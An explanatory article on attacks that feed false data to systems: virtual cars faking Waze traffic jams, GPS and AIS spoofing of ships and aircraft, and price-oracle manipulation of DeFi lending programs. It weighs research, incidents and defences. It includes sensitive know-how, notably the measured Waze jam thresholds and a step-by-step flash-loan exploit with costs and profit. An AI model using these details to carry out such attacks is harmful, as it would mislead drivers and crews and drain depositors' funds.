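Douceur's work on Sybil attacks explains the risk: a server that receives only messages cannot easily determine how many drivers sent them. *Exploiting Social Navigation* (2014) demonstrated a cheap attack of this kind on Waze with up to 15 simulated phones. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) used up to a thousand virtual cars, which were programs that sent Waze invented positions it had no reliable way to check. They also worked out how Waze combined conflicting reports, and presented the work at the MobiSys conference in 2016.

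The experiments ran on the live Waze service, so a false jam could have rerouted real drivers. To avoid this, the researchers chose rural roads with almost no traffic, usually worked between 3 and 5 in the morning, and kept searching the map for other users. They stopped if one came near, which happened twice. They also picked areas with many alternative local roads, so that a false jam wouldn't change anyone's long-distance route. They couldn't see users who had made themselves invisible in the app, but believed there were few of them.

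On three roads in Texas, Waze displayed a jam when its speed estimate fell below these thresholds:

| Type of road | Speed limit | Threshold for a jam |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 65 mph | 40 mph |
| Local road | 45 mph | 20 mph |
| Residential street | 25 mph | 15 mph |

When no other Waze users were around, one slow virtual car was enough to make Waze show a traffic jam. Wang and colleagues repeated the test on 18 roads in five other American states and British Columbia, and it worked every time. If no other car passed, the jam stayed on the map for 25 to 30 minutes.

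Accepting a single report can be reasonable. On a country road at four in the morning, one phone may be the only evidence of a real crash, and a map that waited for a second phone would miss it. But accepting single reports leaves the map with no redundancy on roads where few people drive.

False events were just as easy to create. The researchers tested more than 50 locations three times each, and one virtual car could report any kind of event at any of them. Each event stayed on the map for about half an hour unless two drivers in a row answered "not there".

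They also sent 1,000 virtual cars along an empty, secluded Texas highway in the middle of the night, at 15 mph for an hour, all from one server with one internet address. Waze showed a jam after five minutes and kept showing it until the test ended. The traffic was obviously abnormal, but any filters Waze had at the time failed to block it.

### How Waze weighed conflicting reports

On a busier road, an attacker's slow cars compete with honest drivers who report normal speeds. To find out how Waze combined the two, Wang and colleagues sent a slow group and a fast group of virtual cars past the same place at the same time and varied the ratio between them. The speed on the map did not match the ordinary average. It did match this formula:

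S = (S_maj × N_maj + S_avg × N_min) / (N_maj + N_min)

N_maj and N_min are the numbers of cars in the larger and smaller groups, S_maj is the speed of the larger group, and S_avg is the ordinary average speed of all the cars.

Suppose three cars on a highway report 25 mph and two report 65 mph. Their ordinary average is (3 × 25 + 2 × 65) / 5 = 41 mph, just above the 40 mph threshold, so a map that used it would show no jam. The formula gives (3 × 25 + 2 × 41) / 5 = 31.4 mph, so the map shows the road in red.

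The formula shrinks the influence of the smaller group. If that group makes up a share q of the cars, its speed gets a weight of q² instead of q. Two cars in five get a weight of 0.16 instead of 0.4, and one car in ten gets 0.01 instead of 0.1. A tractor doing 10 mph among nine cars doing 65 mph would lower the ordinary average by 5.5 mph, but it lowers the formula's result by only about 0.5 mph. This protects the map against stragglers, faulty phones and attackers with few virtual cars.

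Once an attacker has the larger group, the same formula discounts the honest drivers. With 100 honest cars at 65 mph, an attacker would need 72 virtual cars at 5 mph, or 167 at 25 mph, to push an ordinary average below 40 mph. Under the formula, the attacker needs 101 in either case. The formula therefore makes attacks with absurdly low speeds harder but attacks with believable speeds easier. Requiring a majority makes sense when each car is expensive, but one ordinary server could run a thousand virtual cars with hardly any load.

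Wang and colleagues inferred the formula from outside Waze, which may have used a different calculation that gives similar results. The map showed a speed only where it showed a jam, so in most tests even the fast cars had to stay below the threshold. On the highway, for example, the two groups drove at 10 and 30 mph. The researchers then raised the fast cars' speed above the threshold, and the formula still predicted the displayed speed correctly when slow cars outnumbered fast ones. They could not test the formula when most cars drove at normal speeds, as in the tractor example, because the map then showed no speed.

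In another test, three slow virtual cars drove through an area every ten minutes, while two fast ones simulated honest drivers. The jam lasted for all 50 minutes of the test. Without new slow cars, the jam would soon have disappeared, because Waze removed a jam within two to five minutes once its estimate returned to normal.

### From a false jam to a detour

Waze then automatically moved a user to a detour, but only when its false estimate of the time through the jam exceeded the time for the detour. An attacker therefore also has to consider what other roads are available. There were no other users for miles around, so the researchers could only reroute themselves.

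Google Maps took the false accidents, roadworks and objects on the road from Waze and displayed them about two minutes later without verification. It did not display the false jams. A driver who checked a Waze accident against Google Maps would have found only a copy of the same false report. Sandy Island spread between data sets in the same way. Wang and colleagues did not report whether the false events also changed Google's routes.

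### A record of physical meetings

Making every phone prove its location would require new hardware in the phones or in the mobile network. Wang and colleagues proposed a cheaper defence that relies on a virtual car being unable to physically meet a real one. When two phones report nearby positions, Waze would ask one to broadcast a random code over Wi-Fi and the other to send back the code it received. In a trial with two cars on a highway at about 65 mph, the second phone picked up the signal 98% of the time within 80 metres and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

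Each successful exchange adds a link to a graph in which the points are devices and the links are meetings. An attacker can easily invent meetings between his own virtual cars, but to link them to honest drivers he has to drive around with a real phone. His virtual cars therefore form a cluster that connects to the rest of the graph only through the few phones he owns.

An existing algorithm called SybilRank can find such a cluster. It starts at a few trusted points, such as the Wi-Fi networks of known cafés and hotels, and calculates where short random walks along the links are likely to end. Few walks pass through the attacker's phones and reach the virtual cars, so these get low scores. (The algorithm also adjusts each score for the number of links a device has.)

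Wang and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated graph of 10,000 honest users and 1,000 virtual cars because they knew of no sufficient public data on real drivers' movements. They measured the chance that a random virtual car scores lower than a random honest user, where 50% is no better than guessing. If the attacker used one real phone, the chance was above 98% even after that phone had made 50,000 links. The attacker needed at least 500 real phones to bring it down to 50%. These figures depend on the simulated pattern of meetings, and the researchers did not claim that they would match Waze's real graph.

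The chance of finding a group fell from 99% for 100 virtual cars to 95% for 50 and 90% for 20. The researchers did not test groups of fewer than 20, although one car had been enough to fake a jam on an empty road and three had sustained a jam for 50 minutes. An attacker who needs so few could also use real phones, bring them near other drivers, and then have them report false speeds.

The traffic service also has to use the ranking to decide which devices to ignore. In one calculation, Wang and colleagues marked the lowest-scoring 10%, or 1,100 of the 11,000 devices, as virtual. Even with a perfect ranking, that group would include at least 100 honest users. A new user whose phone had not yet encountered any other device would have no score to distinguish them from a virtual car.

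The system would also reduce privacy. Other drivers could not identify anyone from the random codes, but Waze would have a record of which users had been near each other. Deployment would require enough users to build up the graph, and an app that occasionally turns on Wi-Fi broadcasting in the background. This would probably use little battery, since each recorded meeting could stay valid for months. Waze does not seem to have announced any such system.

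### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

In *Google Maps Hacks*, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert (2020) describes how he turned a green street red on Google Maps by pulling 99 smartphones along it in a handcart. Records of meetings between devices would have done little to stop him, because his phones were real. His video includes the street outside Google's Berlin office. According to The Next Web's *Artist fakes Google Maps traffic jam with 99 phones*, he made the walk the previous summer and published the work for the 15th birthday of Google Maps.

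Weckert got the idea at a May Day demonstration, as he explained in Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020). Google Maps showed a huge traffic jam where he was standing, but the street was full of people and there were no cars nearby. He reasoned that he could create the same effect with phones alone, without the crowd. It took him more than a year to gather enough borrowed and rented phones, each with its own SIM card and Google account.

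The trick worked only under certain conditions. 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams* reports Weckert as saying that the phones had to keep moving and that he often had to pull the cart up and down the same street. When another vehicle using Google Maps drove past, the street went back to normal on the map. Android Police (2020) reported that the phones needed to be running navigation. Weckert ran it on all of them but later said this may have been unnecessary, and he thought hardly any of the demonstrators had been using it.

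The passing vehicle is the most informative detail, because one fast car could not have outweighed 99 slow phones if Google had used the formula that Wang and colleagues inferred for Waze. Google may have treated a freely moving car as proof that the street was clear. That would be reasonable, since slow phones can belong to pedestrians but a phone moving at 50 km/h is almost certainly in a vehicle. Such a rule would make it hard to fake a jam on a busy street, but the only evidence for it is one man's account of what he saw on a screen.

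Google did not dispute the performance. A spokesperson told 9to5Google that Maps normally treats many devices running the app in one place as evidence of a jam, and that this unusual case had taken advantage of that. The company said it could already distinguish cars from motorcycles in several countries, but had not yet worked out how to recognize travel by wagon.

Nobody independently measured whether any drivers changed their route. Weckert describes rerouting as a result of the red street, but his evidence was a "subjective feeling" that traffic had changed, as he told Vice in *This man created traffic jams on Google Maps using a red wagon*. He also kept the date secret to protect the accounts he had borrowed, so nobody could compare his video with that day's traffic counts.

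A red line on the map does not prove that the routing software recommended another street, because the coloured lines and the routing can work separately. Android Authority's *It's not just you* (2026) reported that a fault in July 2026 removed the coloured lines from Google Maps while route calculations continued to work.

### What the companies changed

The 2016 research by Wang and colleagues also showed that virtual cars could follow real Waze users around the map. Waze responded quickly to this finding, telling the press that it had introduced safeguards, according to Sophos' *How to prevent snoops from stalking you in Waze with ghost drivers* (2016). Waze said it knew of no such attack on unwitting users. A new version of the app in April 2016 sent a phone's position only while its owner was driving, and hid the start and end of each trip.

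These changes protect privacy, but they don't stop a virtual car from falsely reporting a low speed. *Ghost Riders*, a later journal version of the paper, reports that Wang and colleagues were working with the Waze team and that their findings had led to significant improvements in security and privacy. The thresholds and the formula may have changed since then.

It is less clear what Google did about handcarts. *Google Maps Hacks*, the Japan Media Arts Festival's page about an award Weckert won, says Google told him it was working on distinguishing vehicles, including handcarts. In the Android Authority interview, Weckert had said that Google had not contacted him directly. Neither source shows that Google finished the work.

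Google has checks on reported events. Fakti.bg's *Google Maps has started showing non-existent accidents* explains that the app asks passing drivers whether an incident is still there, that unconfirmed reports should expire, and that Google can hide new reports from an account that submits too many. In October 2026 some of these checks failed, and accident icons covered the roads around Chicago, in some cases for about 17 hours. The likely cause was a server fault, since one user could hardly have submitted so many reports.

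### Recent research and accidental tests

No one appears to have published a new test of false traffic jams on a live map in 2025 or 2026. The closest work is *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025), which used false satellite signals to move a phone's position in Google Maps. UNIAN's *Эксперимент с 99 смартфонами обманул Google Maps и создал фейковую пробку* retells Weckert's performance, though it reads like news of a recent experiment.

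*PRADA* (2024) considers a different attack, which uses false navigation requests. If a service spreads drivers over several roads according to how many people want to travel, requests for fake trips can divert real drivers without any false speed data. For detection, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) proposes comparing traffic data with records from normal operation. However, a real crash also makes traffic differ from those records, and drivers want the map to show it.

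The best recent evidence that false map information moves real traffic comes from an apparent error. One Tuesday morning in 2026, Google's traffic service showed a section of the A3, a major German motorway, as closed near Wiesbaden. The police said it had been open the whole time. Many drivers left the motorway, and queues formed at the exits and on nearby roads, according to Večernji list's *Tisuće vozača skrenulo s autoceste zbog jedne pogreške*. Google said it would investigate, and nothing so far points to an attack. A closure is also a stronger signal than a jam, because it rules a road out instead of making it slower.

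In 2019, a real accident near Denver led Google Maps to send about 100 cars off the road to the airport and onto a muddy private track, as Arvinte (2026) recounts in *Cum și de ce te păcălește Waze uneori*. The routing depended on the map of the roads as well as on the speeds, and volunteers maintain Waze's map. Arvinte cites Waze's forums, where users complain of vandalism and few protections, although Waze places restrictions on edits to critical infrastructure.

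### Why researchers test where nobody drives

Waze did not disclose its thresholds, formula or filters, so a simulation would have had to rely on assumptions about them. By testing the live service, Wang and colleagues could measure the thresholds, infer the formula and find a gap in the filters. They also found that false events reached Google Maps but false jams did not, which could not have been predicted from the design of either app.

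The safeguards that made the tests acceptable also made the attack easier. On an empty road at four in the morning, no real drivers were sending data that conflicted with the virtual cars, and the two fast cars in the 50-minute test belonged to the researchers. The number of virtual cars needed to jam a city street at rush hour has only been calculated from the formula. Measuring it would mean misleading people who had not agreed to take part, which might delay an ambulance or send drivers down a muddy track. The researchers submitted their plan to their university's ethics board before the measurements began. The board replied that the study could be exempt, but the researchers still stopped whenever a stranger appeared.

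The companies could go further without that risk. They could feed false reports and a day's real traffic data into a copy of the live system, then count how many recommended routes change. No driver would receive those routes.

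## Monitoring records of false positions in aviation and shipping

A phone estimates its position from satellite signals, and traffic maps treat that estimate as an observation. Ships and aircraft estimate their positions in the same way and broadcast them, and several companies archive the broadcasts. These archives show the effects of false satellite signals sent by armies on a scale that no researcher could attempt. They rarely contain the true positions, so analysts have to work out which of the recorded positions are false.

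### How a receiver estimates its position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its location and the time. The receiver notes when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. Its clock is cheap, and an error of a millionth of a second changes every distance by 300 metres, so the receiver has to solve for the clock error as well as its three coordinates. For satellite i, the measured distance is

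ρᵢ = |sᵢ − r| + cb + eᵢ

where sᵢ is the satellite's location, r the receiver's location, c the speed of light, b the clock error and eᵢ the measurement error. Four satellites are enough to find the four unknowns. With a fifth, the receiver can run a residual test, and with a sixth it can usually tell which satellite is faulty.

A ship on a straight canal shows what the test can miss. Four transmitters stand at −50, 0, 100 and 150 km along the canal, and the ship is at 40 km. Its clock error adds 3 km to every measured distance. Anywhere between the middle two transmitters, the ship's measured distances to the first two must differ by 50 km, and so must its distances to the last two.

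| Signals | Measured distances (km) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| genuine | 93, 43, 63, 113 | ship at 40 km |
| first transmitter wrong by 2 km | 95, 43, 63, 113 | alarm |
| all four false | 98, 48, 58, 108 | ship at 45 km, no alarm |
| all four false and 7 km later | 105, 55, 65, 115 | ship at 45 km, no alarm |

Coordinated errors leave no residual, as in the electricity grid, but they are easier to produce with GPS. The grid attacker had to tamper with several meters, while one radio transmitter can imitate every satellite because the format of civilian GPS signals is public and most of them carry no proof of origin.

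The last row describes a ship farther from the attacker's transmitter. All four signals reach it later by the same amount, which changes the clock error the receiver calculates but not the position it calculates. A single transmitter can therefore make the receivers on all ships in range calculate the same false position.

In June 2013 a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys demonstrated such an attack, with permission, on a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. From the deck, they broadcast signals that matched the real ones and slowly increased the power until the yacht's receivers followed the false signals. They then made the calculated position drift to one side. The crew corrected for this apparent drift and so steered the yacht off its intended course, while the display showed a straight line and no alarm went off. This was a controlled test in which the team knew the yacht's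 true position and stood close to its antenna. An attacker on shore would find it harder to match the real signals as smoothly.

### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming drowns out the satellites' signals so that the receiver loses its position, while spoofing replaces the position with a false one. Hunt (2026) explains in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* that both are easy because the signals travel more than 20,000 kilometres and are very weak when they arrive.

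Jamming poses relatively little risk to most business aircraft because they can navigate by other means, according to NBAA (2024), the American business aviation association. The association is far more concerned about spoofing, because the aircraft's systems still treat the false data as valid. Some attackers jam first and then spoof. A receiver that has lost the real satellites has to search for signals again and may find the stronger false ones.

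### Warships that were somewhere else

Large ships broadcast their identity, position, speed and course through the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to help prevent collisions. Aircraft have a similar system called ADS-B. Tracking services collect these reports and generally treat them as ground truth. A ship can broadcast a false position because someone has fooled its navigation receiver or because its crew is doing so deliberately. Someone can also send a tracking service false reports about a ship that isn't broadcasting.

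Bjorn Bergman, an analyst who studies ship movements, first noticed invented tracks among sailing boats. A website for simulated races had fed its imaginary boats into a public AIS service. Shore antennas appeared to have picked up the boats hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic, but these antennas reach about 60 miles at most.

Bergman's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, published by Global Fishing Watch in July 2021, reports that nine Swedish navy vessels appeared to be on manoeuvres in the Baltic that February. The navy confirmed that the positions were false. Bergman found a pattern in the technical details of the false position messages and searched a global archive for it. He found suspect tracks for nearly a hundred vessels, almost all of them warships, between August 2020 and July 2021.

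Bergman then compared the tracks with satellite images. European radar satellites cover most places in Europe about every other day and reliably detect ships over 50 metres long, even through cloud. For 15 navy vessels from seven countries, an image covered the place and time of a suspect track, and each time there was no ship at the reported position. One image showed two fishing boats of 27 and 35 metres but not the 100-metre American survey ship that was supposedly nearby. Bergman also checked the same vessels' ordinary tracks, and the images always showed a ship in the right place, which suggests that the navy vessels were not just hard to see from space.

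The other tracks are only suspected to be false, because no image coincided with them. Nobody knows who made them or how they entered the data. In one case, a receiver in Poland reported a ship more than 300 miles away, far beyond its normal range, but in other cases the receiver was close to the reported position.

False tracks like these do not directly affect how ships avoid one another at sea, but they could mislead a government. In June 2021, AIS showed the British destroyer HMS Defender sailing from Odesa to a naval base in Russian-occupied Crimea while a webcam showed it in port. Days later it did sail through the disputed waters off Crimea, and Russia claimed to have fired warning shots. Bergman worries that a false track could serve as a pretext for such a confrontation.

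Satellite images can also expose crews that broadcast false positions. Global Fishing Watch found strong evidence that four tankers did this in the Black Sea in early 2023, probably to hide visits to Russian ports. Bergman later automated the process of comparing radar images with AIS data, according to Nautilus' *How Illegal Fishing Ships Hide*.

### How many flights

Counts of affected flights vary because organisations count different things. OPSGROUP's *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024), from an association of flight operators, counts spoofed flights. SkAI Data Services, a Swiss company, tracks affected flights with the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, and The Wall Street Journal (2024) and Hunt report its figures. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), from the trade body for air traffic control, attributes its count of incidents to OPSGROUP's working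 group. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) reports a count of events made by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency.

| Source | Period | Count | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPSGROUP | January 2024 | 300 a day | spoofed flights |
| OPSGROUP | August 2024 | about 1,500 a day | spoofed flights |
| CANSO | August 2024 | over 3,000 a day | spoofing and jamming incidents |
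| The Wall Street Journal | August 2024 | over 1,100 a day | spoofed flights |
| EconoTimes | January 2023 to September 2024 | 36,253 in total | interference events |
| Hunt | April 2026 | about 900 a day | flights with GPS interference |

CANSO's tenfold increase also starts from 300 a day in January 2024, so it may compare an earlier count of spoofing alone with a later count of spoofing and jamming together. ICAO's total averages about 57 events a day. OPSGROUP counted 41,000 spoofed flights in one month, so either each ICAO event covers many flights or ICAO recorded only a small part of the total.

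Counts of aircraft affected by GPS disruption can differ widely by source. In November 2026, flight-tracking data indicated that about 50 aircraft over the Netherlands had GPS trouble for roughly twenty minutes, but only seven reported it to air traffic control, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands*. The controllers thought jamming was the likely cause.

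The figures of 1,100 and 900 come from the same tracker, but they don't prove that the problem has eased, because the later one covers interference in general. The later figure is also global, and the problem has worsened in some places. Finland recorded 421 cases in the first two months of 2026 and 1,704 in all of 2025, according to Mondo's *Mape postaju čista fikcija* (2026). That is about seven a day in 2026, up from fewer than five in 2025.

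### How many ships

Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough count for shipping in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, using AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They used a Kalman filter to predict each ship's next position, assuming constant speed and heading. They flagged a report if it was more than 5 km from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots or put the ship on land. They recorded an episode if at least 70% of reports in half an hour were flagged.

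A broken transmitter can also cause an episode of false positions, so the researchers looked for several ships with similar episodes in the same place at the same time. They drew a line from each ship's last plausible position before an episode to its first plausible position afterwards, and searched for places where many lines crossed.

The researchers found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels and identified 31 persistent zones. Independent reports or conflict records supported spoofing in 13 of the zones. Another nine had a distinctive pattern but no outside confirmation, and the evidence for the remaining nine was only suggestive. To check for false alarms, they ran the method on 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, where it never flagged more than 1% of vessels.

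The zone off Gaza matches the last row of the canal table. Dozens of ships appeared to jump to the same small area at an airport in Jordan. In the Black Sea, ships seemed to sail in near-perfect circles.

The count is a lower bound for regional spoofing because the method misses displacements under 5 km, short episodes and attacks on single ships. But the nine unconfirmed zones should be treated with caution. A similar study, *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), flagged events near Amsterdam, Stockholm and Fort Lauderdale that may be data errors. Five of the nine zones are in the North Sea and Baltic. Interference was not new to that region, as *SeaSpoofFinder* also cites independent field observations of it near Kaliningrad.

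The Gulf of Mexico zone is the hardest to interpret. On 31 December 2024, almost 200 ships appeared to jump due north, south, east or west, some by thousands of kilometres. Raymaker and colleagues consider spoofing the best explanation, and found the same event in separate American government data, so it was not just an error by their data supplier. However, each jump changed only a ship's latitude or only its longitude, and a shared software or transmission fault might also cause this. The Canary Islands zone had a sharp peak on the same day, which would be unlikely if each zone had its own local transmitter.

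Counts for the Strait of Hormuz differ even more. According to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026), an expert told a British parliamentary hearing that jamming had affected 970 ships a day there in June 2026. Figures in *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), from UKMTO, the British office that collects incident reports from merchant ships, imply only about 21 complete transits a day between early June and early July. The 970 figure probably includes ships at anchor or elsewhere in the Gulf. UKMTO counts transits from AIS, so it misses ships that have switched AIS off and may miss some with false positions.

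Analysts at Starboard Maritime Intelligence counted at least 1,000 affected ships in the Persian Gulf after war began on 28 February, according to The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf*. *The Strait of Hormuz Has Become a Digital Minefield*, a press release from Pole Star Global, another tracking company, gives a count of 231 affected ships out of 3,396 since 5 March. By August, UKMTO was receiving fewer reports of interference than in March, but traffic was about 90% below its pre-war level, so there were also fewer ships to report it.

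### What a false position does on board

An aircraft's GPS receiver supplies position and time to many other systems. The terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground. If spoofing makes the aircraft appear to be inside a mountain, the system sounds a "pull up" warning, even at cruising altitude. Spoofing can also reset the aircraft's clock, which the text link with air traffic control depends on, and shift the aircraft's position on the cockpit map by miles.

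The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) warns that disconnecting GPS from the flight-management computer protects the computer's position but not the terrain warning or the weather radar. Its guidance suggests switching off the look-ahead part of the terrain warning at cruising altitude if the approved procedure allows it. This prevents false alarms, but pilots must remember to switch the function back on before they descend. Hunt reports that Ron Hay, president of the international pilots' federation, fears that crews will get used to false alarms and stop trusting the system.

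Experts disagree about how dangerous spoofing is. The working group called the danger "extremely significant", according to Aviation Week's *Spoofing*. Safety officials said in 2024 that spoofing had disrupted flights without posing major safety risks, The Wall Street Journal reported.

No completed official inquiry appears to have established spoofing as the cause of an accident. The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 and was stuck for more than five weeks. Several independent analyses attribute the grounding to spoofing, but the company has not publicly confirmed it, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. Raymaker and colleagues found that other ships' reported positions had jumped to the same false line in January, with latitudes matching to the fifth decimal place, or about a metre. The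 match is strong evidence of a common source, but it doesn't show why the crew failed to notice the false position.

An Azerbaijan Airlines aircraft crashed in Kazakhstan on 25 December 2024, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. Its pilots had lost GPS. According to Mondo, this kept them from landing at their planned airport but was not the primary cause of the crash. Early findings pointed to air defence systems. In March 2026 investigators were still preparing their final report, according to The Astana Times' *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage* (2026).

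Australian investigators completed an inquiry into a near-grounding on the Great Barrier Reef in 2022, in which a GPS malfunction had given the ship a false position. ATSB's *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef* explains that a traffic monitoring operator saw an unusual grounding alert and took it for an error, so nobody warned the crew in time. Spoofing could lead to the same mistake, especially where false alerts are common.

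### Inertial systems and signed messages

An inertial system works out its position by measuring acceleration and rotation from a known starting point. It needs no radio signals, but its error grows, typically by a mile or so for each hour of flight in an airliner. Many aircraft therefore use GPS to correct it, so false GPS data corrupt the inertial position too. The working group advises crews to switch off this hybrid mode. Comparing GPS with a separate inertial system easily reveals a sudden jump of 50 km, but not a false position that drifts away slowly enough to look like ordinary inertial error.

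Galileo, the European Union's satellite system, has offered signed navigation messages as an operational service since July 2025. Each satellite sends a code that it calculates from its message with a secret key, then reveals the key about half a minute later so that receivers can check the code. By then the key is useless for forging current messages, provided the receiver's clock is roughly right. This stops attackers from inventing a satellite's message, but only for receivers that support the service.

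The signature covers a satellite signal's content, but the receiver calculates its position from when the signal arrives. An attacker can therefore record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay, a technique called meaconing. The signatures remain valid, and the receiver can calculate a wrong position without detecting anything unusual, according to *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025). The study proposes detecting spoofing by comparing signal strengths, which are unnaturally similar when the signals come from one transmitter. Signing satellite messages also doesn't prevent jamming or invented AIS tracks. If ships signed their AIS reports, outsiders could no longer fabricate a warship's track, but a ship with a deceived receiver would still sign its false position.

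Crews still need a way to navigate without satellites. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency has told shipping companies to make sure their ships can, and The National reports that captains are retraining with charts.

### Intent and avoided harm

Broadcast data are good for showing where false positions occur and how long they last. Raymaker and colleagues argue that persistent zones can also give early warning, because their method flagged both the Red Sea line and the Strait of Hormuz before the events that made them well known. The Red Sea case supports this. The Hormuz case shows that interference existed there a year earlier, but not that it predicted a war. A fair test would also count the persistent zones where nothing serious followed.

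It is hard to tell from the same data who is responsible, because AIS contains the position a receiver calculated and not the signal it received. The National's report describes Iran as the main source of interference in the Gulf, while The Insider mentions the United Arab Emirates and Qatar as other possible sources. Off Gaza, peaks in spoofing coincided with escalations in the fighting, which suggests that air defences were targeting drones and affected ships by accident. But the researchers marked nine escalations in about ten weeks, so some overlap was likely by chance.

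A motive is easier to infer for sanctioned tankers, when one ship has a false track and its neighbours do not. Raymaker and colleagues identified between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels that were probably falsifying their own positions. Switching AIS off would be simpler, but insurers and ports treat a missing signal as a warning sign.

Harm that crews prevented is even harder to measure. Most of the 2,663 ships with episodes presumably continued safely, but their tracks don't show whether the false positions were harmless or an officer noticed them on radar. Logbooks and near-miss reports could help distinguish these cases, though the Dutch incident suggests that many crews would not report anything.

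## Transaction records of manipulated price feeds

Blockchains keep a better record than archives of ship positions, which contain false values and usually lack the true ones. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers hold in identical copies. Some blockchains also store programs that hold money and pay it out by fixed rules, and anyone can look up the payments these programs made and the prices they used. Some of the programs lend money, and attackers have repeatedly emptied them by getting them to use false prices.

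### How a lending program values collateral

The borrowers are anonymous, so the collateral they deposit is the only security for their loans. The program limits each loan to

largest loan = f × q × P

where q is the amount of the asset the borrower deposits, P is its price, and f is the collateral factor, which leaves a safety margin. Zhong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *DeFiScope*, use a factor of 0.75 as an example for ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. At a price of 2,000 USDC, a token worth about one US dollar each, 100 ETH supports a loan of up to 150,000 USDC. If the price later falls too far, the program sells the collateral at a discount to repay the loan.

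The program gets P from an oracle, a service that supplies outside facts the program cannot observe, and acts on that price as ground truth. If the oracle reports 4,000 USDC, a borrower can take a loan of 300,000 USDC against the same 100 ETH, abandon the collateral, which is worth 200,000, and be 100,000 better off. The people whose deposits the program lent out bear the loss. *Vault as a credit instrument* (Zbandut and Goldstein, 2026) lists both manipulated and late oracle prices among the risks to such depositors.

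Some oracles, such as Chainlink, have a network of operators who collect prices from outside exchanges. Others read the price from an exchange on the same blockchain. The second method is cheap and always up to date, but anyone with enough money can change the price by trading on that exchange.

### The cost of moving a price

Many of these exchanges have no buyers and sellers who quote prices to each other. Instead, depositors fill a pool with two assets, and traders swap one for the other. In the most common design, a trade must leave the product of the two amounts unchanged:

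x · y = k

If the pool holds x ETH and y USDC, the price of one ETH is y/x. Buying ETH adds USDC to the pool and removes ETH, so the price rises. To multiply the price by m while keeping the product xy constant, a trader has to multiply y by √m and divide x by √m, which means paying y(√m − 1) USDC for x(1 − 1/√m) ETH.

In a pool with 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, the price of ETH is 2,000 USDC. To double it, a trader pays 2,000,000 × (√2 − 1), or about 828,427 USDC, and receives about 292.9 ETH, before fees. The average price paid is about 2,828 USDC per ETH. If ETH still costs 2,000 USDC elsewhere, the purchase is worth about 585,786 USDC, and the trader loses about 242,600 USDC.

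He can avoid nearly all of that loss by selling the ETH back to the pool before anyone else trades, because the formula works the same way in both directions. If the pool charges 0.3% on each trade, the round trip costs him about 3,500 USDC. The cost of doubling the price is proportional to the size of the pool.

### Borrowing the money for one transaction

The trader still needs about 830,000 USDC to start, but he can borrow it for the length of one transaction. A blockchain transaction can combine many steps, and either all of them take effect or none do. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (Xiong, Liu and Li, 2026) explains that services such as Aave use this to offer flash loans. Anyone can borrow without collateral if the same transaction repays the loan and a fee. If it does not, the blockchain cancels every step, including the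 loan. The lender therefore takes no credit risk and has no reason to ask who the borrower is.

Suppose a lending program takes its ETH price directly from the pool above when someone requests a loan. An attacker, who needs no capital of his own beyond the transaction fee, takes a flash loan of 1,030,900 USDC. He spends 200,000 on 100 ETH at the normal price and deposits it as collateral. He then spends the other 830,900, including the pool's fee, on ETH from the pool, which doubles the pool's price, and borrows 300,000 USDC from the lending program. Finally, he sells the ETH he bought from the pool back to it for 827,400, repays the flash loan and keeps about 96,500 USDC, less the flash loan fee.

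In general, an attacker who abandons his collateral makes a profit if

(f · m − 1) · q · P > C

where P is the true price and C is everything he spends on moving it, including fees. With a collateral factor of 0.75, he has to raise the price by more than a third to gain anything. A factor of 0.5 would force him to more than double it, though honest borrowers would also get smaller loans. His gain cannot exceed what the lending program has available to lend, so the attractive targets are programs that hold a lot of money and take their price from a small pool.

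### Averaging over time

A designer can make the program use the average price over a period, weighting each price by how long it lasted. A price that appears and disappears within one transaction then has no weight. To affect the average, the attacker has to leave the false price in place until the next block, or batch of transactions, which Ethereum adds every 12 seconds. A flash loan cannot last that long, so he needs his own capital. Once his transaction is over, other traders can sell ETH to the pool at the inflated price, which is how he loses the 242,600 USDC.

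If the price is m times its normal level for b of the n blocks in an arithmetic average, the average rises by a fraction b(m − 1)/n. With 150 blocks, or half an hour on Ethereum, one block at double the price raises the average by 1/150, or 0.67%. To raise the average by 10% in one block, an attacker must push the price to 16 times its normal level. In the example pool, the attacker would have to spend 6,000,000 USDC on 750 ETH worth 1,500,000 USDC at the normal price.

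The attacker can also reach 10% with a smaller distortion that lasts longer. In this table, other traders restore the normal price at the start of each block, and he distorts it again at the end. The losses exclude fees.

| Price in the pool | Number of blocks | Rise in the average | Attacker's loss to other traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times normal | 1 | 10% | 4,500,000 USDC |
| 2 times normal | 15 | 10% | about 3,640,000 USDC |
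| 1.1 times normal | 150 | 10% | about 680,000 USDC |

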